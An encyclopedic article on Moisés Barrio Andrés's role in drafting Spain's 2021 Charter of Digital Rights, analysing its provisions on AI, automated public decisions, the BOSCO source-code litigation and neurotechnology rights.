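# Moisés Barrio Andrés and Spain's Charter of Digital Rights (2021)

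## How Spain came to write the Charter, and Barrio Andrés's part in it, 2018–2021

The Spanish government adopted the Charter of Digital Rights (*Carta de Derechos Digitales*), a document of 28 numbered sections, on 14 July 2021. It covers people's rights in the digital environment, from data protection and internet access to artificial intelligence and neurotechnology (devices and methods that record, interpret or alter nervous system activity). Courts cannot enforce the Charter as law. The government based it on the work of a group of outside experts and meant it to guide later legislation and public policy.

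Moisés Barrio Andrés was one of that group's five *ponentes*, or rapporteurs, the members listed as drafters of the text. He is a professor of digital law and a *letrado*, or permanent lawyer, of the Council of State, the Spanish government's highest advisory body on legal matters. According to the library entry for his internet law textbook, *Fundamentos del Derecho de Internet*, he also has a doctorate from the Carlos III University of Madrid and more than fourteen years of practice at the Madrid bar.

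Barrio Andrés had written about machines and law well before the government thought of a charter. His September paper for the Elcano Royal Institute, *Robótica, inteligencia artificial y Derecho* (Barrio Andrés, 2018), argued that robots and AI had given rise to a new branch of law, which he called the law of robots. He edited a book of that name the same year. Caballero Trenado's review of the book, *Reseña* (2019), called it the first monograph of its kind in Spanish.

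### The law before the Charter

Barrio Andrés (2021) gave his fullest account of the Charter's background in *Génesis y desarrollo de los derechos digitales*, an article for the journal of the Spanish parliament. The journal accepted the final version in May 2021, two months before the government adopted the Charter.

Barrio Andrés uses "digital rights" to mean all the rights that citizens have in the digital environment, whether the constitution protects them or an ordinary law creates them. He admits that the term is imprecise. It covers new applications of old rights, such as the right to be forgotten, which the Constitutional Court accepted in 2018 as part of the right to data protection. It also covers rights that he thinks a constitution might add, including universal internet access, cybersecurity and a right to truth as a defence against fake news. In most cases, though, he thinks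 it is enough to adapt existing constitutional rights.

Unlike a right based only on a statute, a fundamental right in the Spanish constitution binds every public authority directly and limits what even a parliamentary majority may enact. Barrio Andrés therefore prefers an express constitutional amendment, though he concedes that amendments on rights are very hard to pass and need broad political agreement.

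Barrio Andrés starts from article 18.4 of the 1978 constitution, under which the legislature must limit the use of computing to protect citizens' honour, personal and family privacy, and the full exercise of their rights. Portugal had put a comparable provision in its constitution two years earlier. He reads the Spanish article as a product of its time and sees the influence of Orwell's *1984* in its drafters' fear that computers would process information about people without any control.

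Lawyers then based the protection that the article called for mainly on the fundamental right to the protection of personal data. This right gives people control over information about themselves by letting them find out what an organisation holds on them, correct it, have it deleted once it is no longer necessary, and object when someone uses it for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting it. Barrio Andrés's main Spanish authorities for this right are two Constitutional Court judgments of 2000.

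Barrio Andrés argues that the right to data protection is not enough on its own. He quotes the jurist Artemi Rallo Lombarte, for whom it cannot be stretched further, since many threats to freedom in digital life do not involve personal information. For example, an internet provider that violates net neutrality by slowing down a competitor's video service harms its own customers, but it need not misuse their data. In a lecture to Madrid's academy of notaries in December 2021, published as *La Carta de derechos digitales de España* (Barrio Andrés, 2022), he lists the fields where he finds data protection insufficient, including robotics, artificial intelligence, the neurosciences, freedom of expression, platform liability, employment and the use of software to predict court rulings.

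He gives little argument for this list. He doesn't work through an example from AI or neuroscience in either text that data protection law would miss, and that law plainly covers AI systems that process personal data already. His broader complaint is that a lack of regulation has allowed monopolies to grow, inequalities to spread and online behaviour to be monitored in real time. He adds that our digital footprint, and the correlations that AI extracts from it, are gradually replacing who we are. Some of these harms do involve personal data, but a right that each person exercises over their own data is poorly suited to curbing a monopoly.

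In December 2018, Spain included digital rights beyond data protection in its data protection law, Organic Law 3/2018. The constitution requires an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in the lower house, to develop fundamental rights. Title X of the law (articles 79 to 97) was the first list of digital rights in Spanish legislation. It includes net neutrality, universal internet access, digital education, the right to be forgotten in search engines and social networks, rules on the online accounts of the dead, and the right of employees to disconnect from work. In the preamble, parliament presented the list as a temporary solution until a "desirable future reform" of the constitution.

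Barrio Andrés calls Title X a good starting point, but he says that Parliament inserted it in some haste, that it is poorly drafted, and that several articles repeat duties other laws already imposed. He also says that many of the "new" rights are only statements of intent, without guarantees, which are legal mechanisms such as a court action or a supervisory authority that make a declared right effective. He cites the constitutional lawyer Nicolás Pérez Serrano's maxim that a right is worth in law what its guarantees are worth.

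Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Valencia, reaches much the same verdict on Title X in *La Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2022), the first Spanish monograph on the Charter, which he coordinated. He thinks parliament added the digital rights halfway through the legislative process without enough study. He differs on workplace rights from Barrio Andrés, who counts the employment articles among the law's most significant novelties and points out that employers must draw up an internal policy on disconnection after hearing the workers' representatives. Cotino thinks the right to disconnect, as the law words it, added practically nothing.

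### Expert group, consultations and adoption

On 15 June 2020 the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), part of the economy ministry, set up an expert group to propose a charter of digital rights. A week later ESMARTCITY (2020), a trade news site, published the names of seventeen members. Most were lawyers or law professors, including Barrio Andrés, who was listed as a lawyer of the Council of State. Others included the Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz and people from internet users' associations and campaign groups such as Xnet and the Open Rights Group. Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, professor of administrative law at Carlos III University, coordinated the group and was one of its five rapporteurs, with Susana de la Sierra, Ricard Martínez, Manuela Battaglini and Borja Adsuara. By the time the charter was adopted, Rodolfo Tesone had become the eighteenth member,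 and two ministries and the Spanish Data Protection Agency had sent representatives.

The ministry consulted the public twice. It had no draft in the first round, so SEDIA used its *Consulta pública para la elaboración de una Carta de Derechos Digitales* to ask citizens and organisations open questions about how new technologies affected their rights, which rights the government should include or widen, and what laws or policies they would propose. That round closed on 24 July 2020.

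Carme Artigas, the state secretary in charge of SEDIA, presented a first draft on 17 November 2020 and opened the second round the same day. She explained in *Inteligencia artificial y ‘seudonimato’*, a report by the newspaper *El País*, that the aim was to carry existing rights into the digital world and add some new ones, for instance on AI and neurotechnology. Respondents at first had until 4 December, according to CriptoNoticias, but the ministry then moved the deadline to 20 December, ESMARTCITY reported.

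Barrio Andrés and other members of the group explained the draft at a round table described in Mobile World Capital's *Experts are committed to protect rights regarding freedom, equality and participation*. The ministry also sought an opinion from Spain's national bioethics committee, the Comité de Bioética de España (2021), which debated the draft at its plenary meeting of 27 January 2021.

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented the finished Charter on 14 July 2021. He said the two consultations had drawn more than 250 contributions, according to the government's account, La Moncloa's *Sánchez presents the Digital Rights Charter* (2021). He also said that the Charter "is not regulatory in nature" and that it should guide future legislative projects, and Nadia Calviño, the minister for the economy, called it a compass.

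### Structure and legal status

The adopted text, Gobierno de España's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021), has six blocks.

| Block | Sections | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of freedom | I–VII | identity, data protection, pseudonymity, profiling, cybersecurity, digital inheritance |
| Rights of equality | VIII–XII | non-discrimination, internet access, minors, accessibility |
| Participation and the public space | XIII–XVIII | net neutrality, expression and information, education, dealings with public authorities |
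| Work and business | XIX–XX | employees' rights, freedom of enterprise |
| Specific environments | XXI–XXVI | research data, sustainability, health, culture, AI, neurotechnology |
| Guarantees and effectiveness | XXVII–XXVIII | protection of rights, the government's duty to act |

CriptoNoticias counted 25 headings under five types of rights in the November draft. Barrio Andrés still described a charter of five blocks and 25 rights in his December 2021 lecture, so his figures fit the draft better than the text the government had adopted five months earlier.

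In several pages of preliminary considerations before section I, the government set out the Charter's status. It has no normative character and is subject to the law in force. The government listed statutes that continue to apply, including a remote working law only five days old. The Charter's purpose is to outline how the most relevant existing fundamental rights apply in digital settings, or to describe "instrumental or auxiliary" rights that serve them, not to create new fundamental rights. The phrase "instrumental or auxiliary" leaves some room for the new rights that Artigas had announced in November, because the Charter can contain a right that no earlier text spelled out, provided that it serves an existing fundamental right.

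The wording of many sections matches this modest status. The Charter repeatedly uses the verb "promote" and refers back to existing legislation. Section IX, for example, commits the authorities to promoting affordable internet access for everyone, which Title X of Organic Law 3/2018 had recognised as a right three years earlier. Cotino Hueso finds this timidity odd, because nobody could sue over the Charter and its drafters were therefore free to write a wish list and propose answers to problems that the law had left open. He struggles to find anything in it that legislation or case law had not already settled, although he sees value in having the material in one ordered text.

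In May 2021 Barrio Andrés said that the decision not to draft a legal rule had disappointed quite a few scholars of digital rights. In December he called their disappointment understandable.

### Who wrote what

The description of the Charter's aim changed during the drafting. In May 2021 Barrio Andrés called that aim "descriptive, prospective and prescriptive": the Charter would describe the settings in which rights come into conflict, anticipate future ones, and reaffirm and legitimise the principles, techniques and policies that ought to apply in digital environments. The adopted text replaces "prescriptive" with "assertive" but hardly changes the explanation of that third aim. "Assertive" fits better with a declaration that the text has no normative character. No public document gives the reason for the change or names the person who made it.

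The word "prescriptive", and nearly the whole passage around it, comes from the ministry's introduction to the November draft, SEDIA's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2020), so it would be a mistake to treat it as Barrio Andrés's personal view that later lost out. He may have helped to write that introduction or simply copied it. His article also does not show that the word was still in the working text in May. Its list of rights leaves out net neutrality and digital inheritance, both of which *El País* had found in the November draft, so he was probably not working from the latest version.

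The same difficulty affects every clause of the Charter. According to its first footnote, which was already in the November draft, the members of the group did not reach consensus on every point and do not necessarily share all the proposals. The acknowledgements list the rapporteurs without assigning sections to them. There is no evidence that Barrio Andrés was responsible for section XXV, on artificial intelligence, although his earlier work on robots might suggest it.

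Section XXVII concerns the guarantee of rights in digital environments. Cotino Hueso writes that Barrio Andrés took on a "particular commitment" to this subject while the Charter was being drafted, and Barrio Andrés wrote the chapter on the section in Cotino's book. The subject fits his priorities, since he had ended his May 2021 article by warning that rights without strong legal guarantees are no more than a collection of beautiful phrases.

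Even here, the evidence shows Barrio Andrés's commitment to the subject but does not establish that he wrote the wording. Section XXVII affirms that everyone may seek administrative and judicial protection under existing law, and it promises to promote self-regulation, alternative dispute resolution and a review of procedural legislation. It does not mention the specialised courts for digital disputes that he was proposing under his own name in the same months. The published documents do not show whether he pressed for them inside the group and failed, or kept them for his own writing.

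## What the Charter says about AI and automated decisions, and what has happened since

The Charter that the Spanish government published in July 2021 covers artificial intelligence in Section XXV, which is less than a page long. The section's first paragraph sets out aims for AI, which should centre on the person and their dignity, pursue the common good and avoid doing harm.

The second paragraph sets requirements for the whole life of an AI system, from development onwards. AI-based decisions, processes and uses of data must not discriminate against anyone, whatever the cause of the bias. Systems must be accessible, usable and reliable. There must also be "conditions" of transparency, auditability (outsiders can check the system), explainability, traceability (someone can reconstruct how it reached a result), human oversight and governance. The paragraph doesn't specify who must meet these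 requirements. If someone is refused a loan because of a biased model, the discrimination goes against the paragraph, but it's unclear whether the developer, the bank or a regulator must answer for it.

Only the third paragraph gives individuals rights they can invoke. They can request human oversight and intervention, and contest automated decisions by AI systems that affect their personal and property interests.

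### Public bodies

Section XVIII, on dealings with public authorities, is more specific. Paragraph 6 recognises four rights "in any case":

- Decisions and activities in the digital environment must respect the principles of good government and the ethical principles that guide AI.
- The authority must be open about its use of AI tools in each particular procedure, including the data used, the margin of error, the scope of application, and whether the tool's output decides the matter.
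- People must receive reasons in natural language that they can understand. The reasons must cover the relevant legal rules, the technology and how the authority applied its criteria to the case.
- Discretionary decisions, where the law leaves the authority a choice, belong to people, unless legal rules provide for automated ones with adequate safeguards.

The clause on reasons also lets the person affected ask for an explanation when an official departs from what an automated system proposed. Spanish administrative law already treats departures from the opinions of advisory bodies in this way. As a side effect, an official who overrules the software has one more thing to justify than an official who follows it.

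Paragraph 7 requires an assessment of the impact on digital rights when an authority designs algorithms for automated or semi-automated decisions.

The Charter's wording is much more cautious on source code, the instructions of a program as its programmers wrote them. Under paragraph 6, the law "may regulate" the conditions of transparency and access to source code, especially to check that a system does not produce discriminatory results. Parliament could do that without the Charter, and it could also decide not to. This clause contains no right, unlike the clause on reasons, which a legislator can copy into a statute almost as it stands.

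### Profiling, work, medicine and the courts

The title of section V refers to a right not to be located and profiled, but the text gives weaker protection. Organisations may locate people, profile them or analyse their personality or behaviour for automated decisions only where current law allows it and with the safeguards that the law provides. They must also explain the purpose and the right to object clearly and separately from any other information.

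Section XIX requires employers to tell workers' legal representatives the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. The government had already added this duty to the Workers' Statute, Spain's main employment law, by decree in May 2021, and the Charter repeats it almost word for word. Section XIX also requires a data protection impact assessment for algorithms used at work. The assessment must consider the Charter's AI principles and any discrimination.

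Under Section XXIII.4, diagnostic software, including AI, must not limit the clinical judgement of health staff. This right belongs to the professional, so patients have to rely on the next paragraph, which calls for transparency about the use of algorithms in digital health.

Section XXVII.2 promises to promote the AI-related rights when the justice system uses software to support decisions or predict rulings. Barrio Andrés listed the prediction of rulings among the fields where data protection law falls short.

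### What changed after the consultation

The draft that SEDIA put out in November 2020 differed from the final Charter on several of these points.

| Subject | Draft of November 2020 | Charter of July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based only on automated processes | A right not to be subject to them, unless the law provides otherwise | No such right in section XXV; people may request human intervention and contest the decision |
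| AI that converses with people | A duty to tell people, and human assistance on request | No equivalent |
| AI meant to manipulate people's will | Banned where it affects fundamental rights | No general ban; section X still rules out manipulative profiling of minors |
| Discretionary decisions by authorities | For people only, unless a statute allows automation | For people only, unless legal rules allow automation with safeguards |
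| Algorithms for public decisions | Impact assessment and prior approval | Impact assessment |
| AI tools in public procedures | No specific duty of transparency | Data used, margin of error, scope and role in the decision |
| Source code | Not mentioned | The law may regulate access |

The government strengthened the draft in some ways as well as weakening it. It added a useful right to know a public system's margin of error, and it made human oversight a requirement in section XXV.

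The losses from the draft are more serious, though. Only parliament could have let software make discretionary decisions under the draft, whereas a government regulation appears to be enough under the final wording, so the executive could give itself permission.

Prior approval would have required an authority to sign off each decision-making system before using it, and to define the system's scope and how it works. Cotino Hueso considers section XVIII one of the most complete in the Charter but criticises gaps in it, including the lack of prior approval. The requirement was in the draft, so the government must have removed it deliberately.

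The clauses on chatbots and manipulation may have been dropped for a different reason. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act with rules on both, so the government could expect binding law on them.

### Comparison with the GDPR and the AI Act

Section XXV.3 resembles article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied in Spain since 2018. Under article 22, an organisation may not subject a person to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and cases that the law authorises. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

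The Charter is broader than article 22 because it does not require a decision's effects to be significant and omits the word "solely". The effect of this omission is unclear, because the clause still refers to decisions "taken by" AI systems and may not cover a decision that an official signs after reading an AI system's recommendation.

In other ways, the Charter's provision is narrower than article 22 of the GDPR, which anyone with a real complaint would use instead. It covers only AI, while article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple the program. It gives people a right only to *request* human intervention, which the GDPR entitles them to obtain. It also omits the prohibition that opens article 22.

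The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human supervisors can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are trusting the output too much, override it and stop the system. This article gives no right to the people affected by the systems. Under Article 86, however, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk system for a clear explanation of its part in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision affects them significantly and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Charter's closest equivalent, the right to reasons in section XVIII, applies only to public bodies.

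Not all of the AI Act applies yet, but its prohibitions took effect in February 2025. One bans manipulative techniques that distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, a narrower rule than the clause in the Spanish draft. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. Binding law now covers both subjects that the government dropped from the Charter.

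Article 14 was also due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and public benefits until 2 December 2027. The postponement also covers article 27, which will require public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Article 86 is not postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed, it is doubtful whether anyone can use article 86 before December 2027.

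### BOSCO: who gets the electricity discount

BOSCO is a program that decides who receives the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for low-income households and other groups, such as large families and pensioners on the minimum pension. The ministry responsible for energy has run it since November 2017. Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions, spent almost seven years trying to see BOSCO's source code.

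The Supreme Court explained how the program works in the judgment that ended the case, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). A customer applies to an electricity supplier, which enters the household's details in BOSCO. The program connects to official databases, including those of the tax agency and the social security system. It shows the supplier whether the applicant qualifies as a "vulnerable" consumer, who gets 35% off the energy part of the bill, or a "severely vulnerable" one, who gets 50%. The supplier must follow the result. If the applicant doesn't qualify, BOSCO doesn't give the reason to the supplier or the applicant, who can only complain to the consumer services.

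On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code, and any other document showing how it worked. The ministry did not reply in time, which counts as a refusal under Spanish law. Civio complained to the Transparency Council, which reviews refusals of access to public information. In February 2019, the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property rights. The ministry then handed over a functional analysis of the program and a set of test cases.

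Civio went to court to obtain BOSCO's code. It argued that BOSCO had wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require, and that only the code would show whether there were more errors. A central administrative court dismissed the claim on 30 December 2021, five months after the government adopted the Charter. The judge held that an administrative body, not a program, made the decision, so applicants could challenge it in the ordinary way. He also accepted the government's evidence that publishing the code would help attackers find unknown flaws and reach sensitive data, such as data on disability or gender violence. The Audiencia Nacional, a national court, agreed on appeal in April 2024 and ordered Civio to pay the costs.

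In November 2024, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), published after the foundation had filed its arguments, accused the government of using intellectual property "as an excuse". The government's lawyers also cited security, and the court addressed both points when it ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025.

The judges agreed with the government that copyright protects BOSCO, and rejected Civio's argument that the program is in effect a regulation and so outside copyright. But they said that under the transparency law, copyright does not automatically block access, and the authority has to weigh the harm from disclosure against the interest in it. Copyright lets creators recover their investment, and that purpose matters little when the state has written a program to do a public job and is not competing in a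 market. The ministry could also limit any harm by banning reuse of the code or asking Civio to sign a confidentiality undertaking.

Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had reported that disclosing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more serious. The Supreme Court accepted this as a fact but did not consider it enough to refuse access, because the risk is common to all software and nobody could then ever obtain source code under the transparency law. The judges added that outside scrutiny can reveal flaws early, and that Spain had itself published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID.

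The court weighed these risks against BOSCO's effect on people who need protection. The program gives no reasons for a refusal, and because it is automatic, any mistake in it is repeated across many cases. No independent authority supervised such programs. The functional description was not enough, since only the code would show whether the instructions matched the legal conditions for the discount. The court ordered the ministry to give Civio access to the code.

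### The law that decided the case

The judges decided the case on articles 14 and 16 of the transparency law, Law 19/2013, which they read in the light of article 105.b of the constitution and article 42 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter of Digital Rights had no part in their reasoning. It appears in the judgment only in a quotation from article 23 of Law 15/2022, on equal treatment, which the judges cited as one of several signs that the law favours transparent algorithms. The "Carta" that they rely on elsewhere is the EU Charter.

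A 2013 statute was therefore enough to secure what the government in 2021 had left to a future law. The government's conduct is harder to reconcile with the Charter, because in section XXVIII it undertook to adopt suitable measures to make the Charter effective. The state owned BOSCO's code and could have released it, perhaps with safeguards like those the court later suggested, but its lawyers were still opposing access at the hearing in July 2025.

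BOSCO also reveals a gap in the Charter's wording. The program applies fixed eligibility rules and, as far as the judgment shows, does not learn or infer, so it is probably not AI. In that case, section XXV.3 and the duty to disclose data and margins of error do not cover it, and neither does the AI Act. The right to reasons in plain language still applies because it covers all decisions in the digital environment, and BOSCO's unexplained refusals clearly conflict with it.

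The court said that transparency may "on occasions" require access to the code and that interests must be weighed in each case, so the judgment does not open all public-sector software to inspection. An authority that uses software to select taxpayers for inspection would have a stronger argument for secrecy, since the transparency law expressly protects inspection work. Still, Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* describes the ruling as a key precedent, and Ayuntamiento de Madrid (2025), in a report on transparency, calls it especially relevant in an area where legal opinion had been divided.

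The case gives some support to Barrio Andrés's claim that data protection law cannot deal with AI and similar technologies on its own. Data protection law did apply to BOSCO. In November 2024 the Spanish Data Protection Agency classified its results as automated decisions under article 22. This classification entitles applicants to meaningful information about the program's logic, but the Supreme Court pointed out that this is not the same as a duty to hand over source code. Civio was not an applicant, and the code contains no personal data.

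Civio won using a general law on access to public documents, without needing anything like Barrio Andrés's separate law of robots. The result fits better with his point about guarantees. The transparency law gave Civio a complaints body and a route to the courts, but Civio still needed three rounds of litigation.

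## Neurotechnology, from the Charter's section XXVI to Barrio Andrés's call for new rights

Section XXVI of the Charter, on neurotechnology, grants no rights. Its two paragraphs only set out what a future law may do, although its title refers to "digital rights in the use of neurotechnologies". The section just before it, on AI, at least lets people contest an automated decision.

The administrative lawyer Francisco Velasco Caballero gives examples of neurotechnology in *Neurotecnología, neuroética y neuroderecho* (2025). Headsets with electrodes pick up electrical signals from the brain, and a computer decodes them to help people who have difficulty speaking, or to steer a drone. Hospital machines send electromagnetic pulses into the brain to treat severe depression. A brain–computer interface is a device that connects the brain to a computer.

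### The text and its 2020 draft

Under the first paragraph, the law may regulate the conditions, limits and safeguards for implanting neurotechnologies in people or using them on people. Such a law would have five aims, which resemble proposals researchers made in 2017. That year the neurobiologist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues published an article in *Nature* on four concerns: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. *Metodología para el Derecho de la neurotecnología* (Velasco Caballero, 2026) identifies the list by Yuste and Goering as the Charter's direct inspiration.

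| Aim of a future law (Charter, July 2021) | Draft of November 2020 | Closest proposal of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Guarantee each person's control over their own identity | Preserve identity as a person's awareness of themselves | Agency and identity |
| (b) Guarantee self-determination, sovereignty and freedom in taking decisions | Same | Agency and identity; cognitive liberty |
| (c) Keep data about brain processes confidential and secure, and give the person full control over them | Same | Privacy and consent; mental privacy |
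| (d) Regulate interfaces between people and machines that may affect physical or mental integrity | Same in substance | Mental integrity |
| (e) Ensure that incomplete, unwanted, unknown or biased data, programs or information do not condition decisions based on neurotechnology | Same, plus interference in neural connections | Bias |

Under the second paragraph, the law may protect dignity, equality and non-discrimination by regulating uses of neurotechnology that go beyond therapy and aim to increase people's cognitive or other abilities. The paragraph doesn't specify whether the law should allow, restrict or ban these uses.

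The draft said in both paragraphs that the law "will" regulate neurotechnology. The government changed this to "may" in the final text, as with access to source code in section XVIII. Parliament can therefore decline to legislate without going against the Charter, which it could not have done under the draft.

Two of the aims also lost content. The draft of aim (a) referred to a person's awareness of themselves, which a brain implant might alter. The final wording, "control over their own identity", could equally describe protection against theft of an online account. Aim (e) no longer mentions interference in neural connections. A device can push a person towards a choice by stimulating the brain, without supplying false or biased information, so aim (e) may not cover it, although (b) and (d) probably do.

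The Charter's wording on research is firmer. Under section XXI.6, neuroscience research must guarantee respect for people's dignity, self-determination, privacy and integrity. The Charter therefore makes a clearer commitment to research volunteers than to people who buy headsets.

Velasco Caballero reads section XXVI as a call for individual rights created by ordinary laws rather than by the constitution. The section's title supports this reading, but parliament could pursue its five aims through bans or product controls without giving anyone a right to sue.

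### What the Bioethics Committee wanted

The Comité de Bioética de España had objected to the form of the draft article in January 2021, in a report its members approved unanimously. It welcomed the inclusion of neurotechnology in the Charter but pointed out that the article set out only limits on how to regulate the technology, not rights in the strict sense. It recommended rewriting the article as a list of protected rights with guarantees for each.

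The committee also wanted the Charter to mention freedom of thought. It argued that people had always been able to keep their thoughts from others, and that new devices could end that. It cited a Berkeley laboratory that had used magnetic scanners since 2008 to guess which image a volunteer had in mind, and a Facebook project to type out words that a user was thinking. But it cautioned that access to the human subconscious was still science fiction, and that decoding an image or a word is not the same as decoding a thought.

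Its other two requests were for an express ban on non-therapeutic uses and a reference to dual use, meaning that armies or others could turn the same research to harmful ends. Taken literally, the ban would have covered headbands that people buy to help them concentrate and any brain-controlled computer for healthy users.

The government adopted none of these proposals in section XXVI. It also kept the passage on neuroscience research, which the committee had wanted to delete as superfluous.

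Elsewhere in its report, the committee warned against an inflation of rights, in which each new declaration devalues existing rights. It noted that transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities, also invoke rights and present enhancement as a freedom. A new right could therefore encourage the technology that the right's supporters hoped to restrain. The committee preferred a middle course, in which legislators recognise some new rights and courts derive others from existing law as cases arise.

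### From a fifth to a sixth generation of rights

In his December 2021 lecture, Barrio Andrés said that four "generations" of rights had already developed and that the digital world now required a fifth, which he labelled "5G". Lawyers often count civil and political liberties as the first generation, social and economic rights as the second, and collective rights, such as the right to a healthy environment, as the third, but they agree less about later generations. Barrio Andrés mentioned the neurosciences among the developments with large legal repercussions.

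He gave the scheme little weight, calling talk of generations a fashion and repeating that existing rights usually need only adapting. He cited neurotechnology as an example of a debate the Charter opens about rights the law does not yet recognise and the form they should take.

By 2024 Barrio Andrés had reached a firmer view. In *Los neuroderechos como derechos 6G*, an article for the magazine *Telos*, he called neurorights a sixth generation of human rights. He wanted states to recognise them in an international treaty and in their constitutions.

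His first reason is mental privacy. He quotes a forecast by Yuste and Goering that machines will decode people's mental processes and manipulate the brain mechanisms behind their intentions, emotions and decisions. He expects neurotechnology gradually to replace the keyboard, the mouse and the touchscreen. Anyone who used a computer would then give a company access to their brain signals, an issue that today mainly affects patients and a few enthusiasts. He thinks a constitution might need, at a minimum, to protect people against unauthorised reading of the brain.

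His second reason concerns healthy people who want to improve their abilities. He sees a conflict between a possible freedom to be enhanced and other constitutional values, such as equality and democracy, but does not explain the conflict or say which should take priority. Velasco Caballero describes one way it could arise: if only some people have access to the technology, "cognitive elites" may form in societies that used to be fairly equal. A right to mental privacy would not prevent this, but a right to fair access might, although it would require governments to provide enhancement rather than limit it.

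Barrio Andrés also argues that enhancement needs an international decision, or at least an EU one, to stop people from using the technology for illicit purposes such as controlling behaviour. He doesn't explain why a national law wouldn't be enough. One likely reason is that manufacturers sell devices across the EU's single market, so Spain would struggle to maintain its own ban.

Barrio Andrés calls for new rights more firmly in the article's conclusion than in its body. Early on, he writes that it remains to be determined whether the constitution should include neurorights, but a few lines later he writes that they must be in treaties and constitutions. Between the two statements he only lists tasks for other branches of law: criminal law should punish unauthorised access to brain data, employment law should determine whether employers may use neurotechnology, and procedural law should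 determine whether brain images count as evidence. Parliament could do all of this by ordinary or organic law, without a new fundamental right.

Barrio Andrés cites section XXVI as one of the initiatives that make recognition of new rights pressing, and quotes its five aims in full. He omits the section's second paragraph, on enhancement, although it deals with the conflict he raises at the end of the article. He also does not mention that the government said it did not intend to create new fundamental rights.

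Barrio Andrés's positions of 2021 and 2024 are logically compatible, because "usually" leaves room for neurotechnology as an exception. But he does not make the argument that it is one. He would have to take a specific misuse of neurotechnology and show that the constitutional rights to integrity, privacy, ideological freedom and data protection could not deal with it. Instead he relies on Ienca and Andorno, who concluded that existing human rights were insufficient. By his own summary, they wanted first and foremost to adapt existing rights, and "even" to create new ones.

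Barrio Andrés returned to the subject in an online seminar on 21 January 2025, announced in a Universidad de Valencia poster, *Los neuroderechos en la Carta de Derechos Digitales de España* (2025). The poster gives only his name, the title and the practical details. There seems to be no published text or recording, so it is unclear whether he defended or changed the 2024 position. The title places neurorights in the Charter, though section XXVI does not use the word.

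### The case for starting with existing law

Velasco Caballero, who teaches at the Autonomous University of Madrid, helps to lead research on neuroscience and law under a publicly funded agreement to develop the Charter. He argues that lawyers should find out what existing law covers before they propose new laws or new rights. His own survey shows that it covers a good deal:

- EU rules on medical devices apply to brain stimulators, even those that manufacturers sell without any medical purpose.
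- The GDPR treats brain data as personal data. If the data reveal someone's health or thoughts, its stricter rules on sensitive data may apply.
- The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation could cover a device that reads a worker's brain signals and responds with subliminal stimuli to improve concentration.
- The EU's 2024 directive on defective products includes harm to psychological health.
- Spain's criminal code punishes the disclosure of secrets, which can reasonably include brain data, and physical injury to the brain.

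He also finds gaps in existing law. The GDPR has broad exceptions to its ban on processing sensitive data. Regulators assess non-medical stimulators through a procedure designed to weigh health risks against health benefits, but these devices have no health benefits. Spain's biomedical research law protects participants in experiments but does not cover wider risks, such as military use or the social effects of enhancement. Because parliament has not considered the specific risks of neurotechnology, officials and judges have to do so case by case. He concludes that special rules are advisable, although there is no legal vacuum.

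Velasco Caballero and Barrio Andrés both want more legislation, but they disagree about whether it should take the form of fundamental rights. Velasco Caballero considers the proposed neurorights more ethical than legal, because they do not specify what they protect, how far, or against whom. He adds that a focus on individual rights pushes social questions into the background. This objection is a serious problem for Barrio Andrés, because his concern about equality and democracy is a social question.

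Velasco Caballero also asks which text is supposed to be insufficient: the Spanish constitution, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights or the UN covenant on civil and political rights. A gap in one may not matter if another fills it. Courts can also extend a right. He notes that in 2000 Spain's Constitutional Court derived the right to data protection from article 18.4 of the constitution, which doesn't name it. Barrio Andrés relies on the same judgment, so he can hardly deny that the court could do something similar for brain data.

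However, the judgment came 22 years after the constitution, and courts can rule only when a case reaches them. Velasco Caballero also admits that Spain has no general constitutional right to liberty like Germany's, so a court would have to fit each misuse of neurotechnology into a narrower right. This is a better argument for constitutional reform than any in the *Telos* article.

Chile took that route in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court applied the provision in *Girardi v Emotiv* to protect brain data from commercial use. An express clause can therefore quickly give a court a basis for a ruling. Colorado, California and Montana have since protected brain data by ordinary statute, which suggests that regulating commercial use, at least, does not require a constitutional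 amendment.

Other Spanish scholars doubt the need for new rights too. Herrán Ortiz (2023), in *A vueltas con los neuroderechos*, treats it as an open question whether such rights are a necessity or a whim. Elizalde Carranza (2025) finds it "not evident" that international human rights protection is insufficient.

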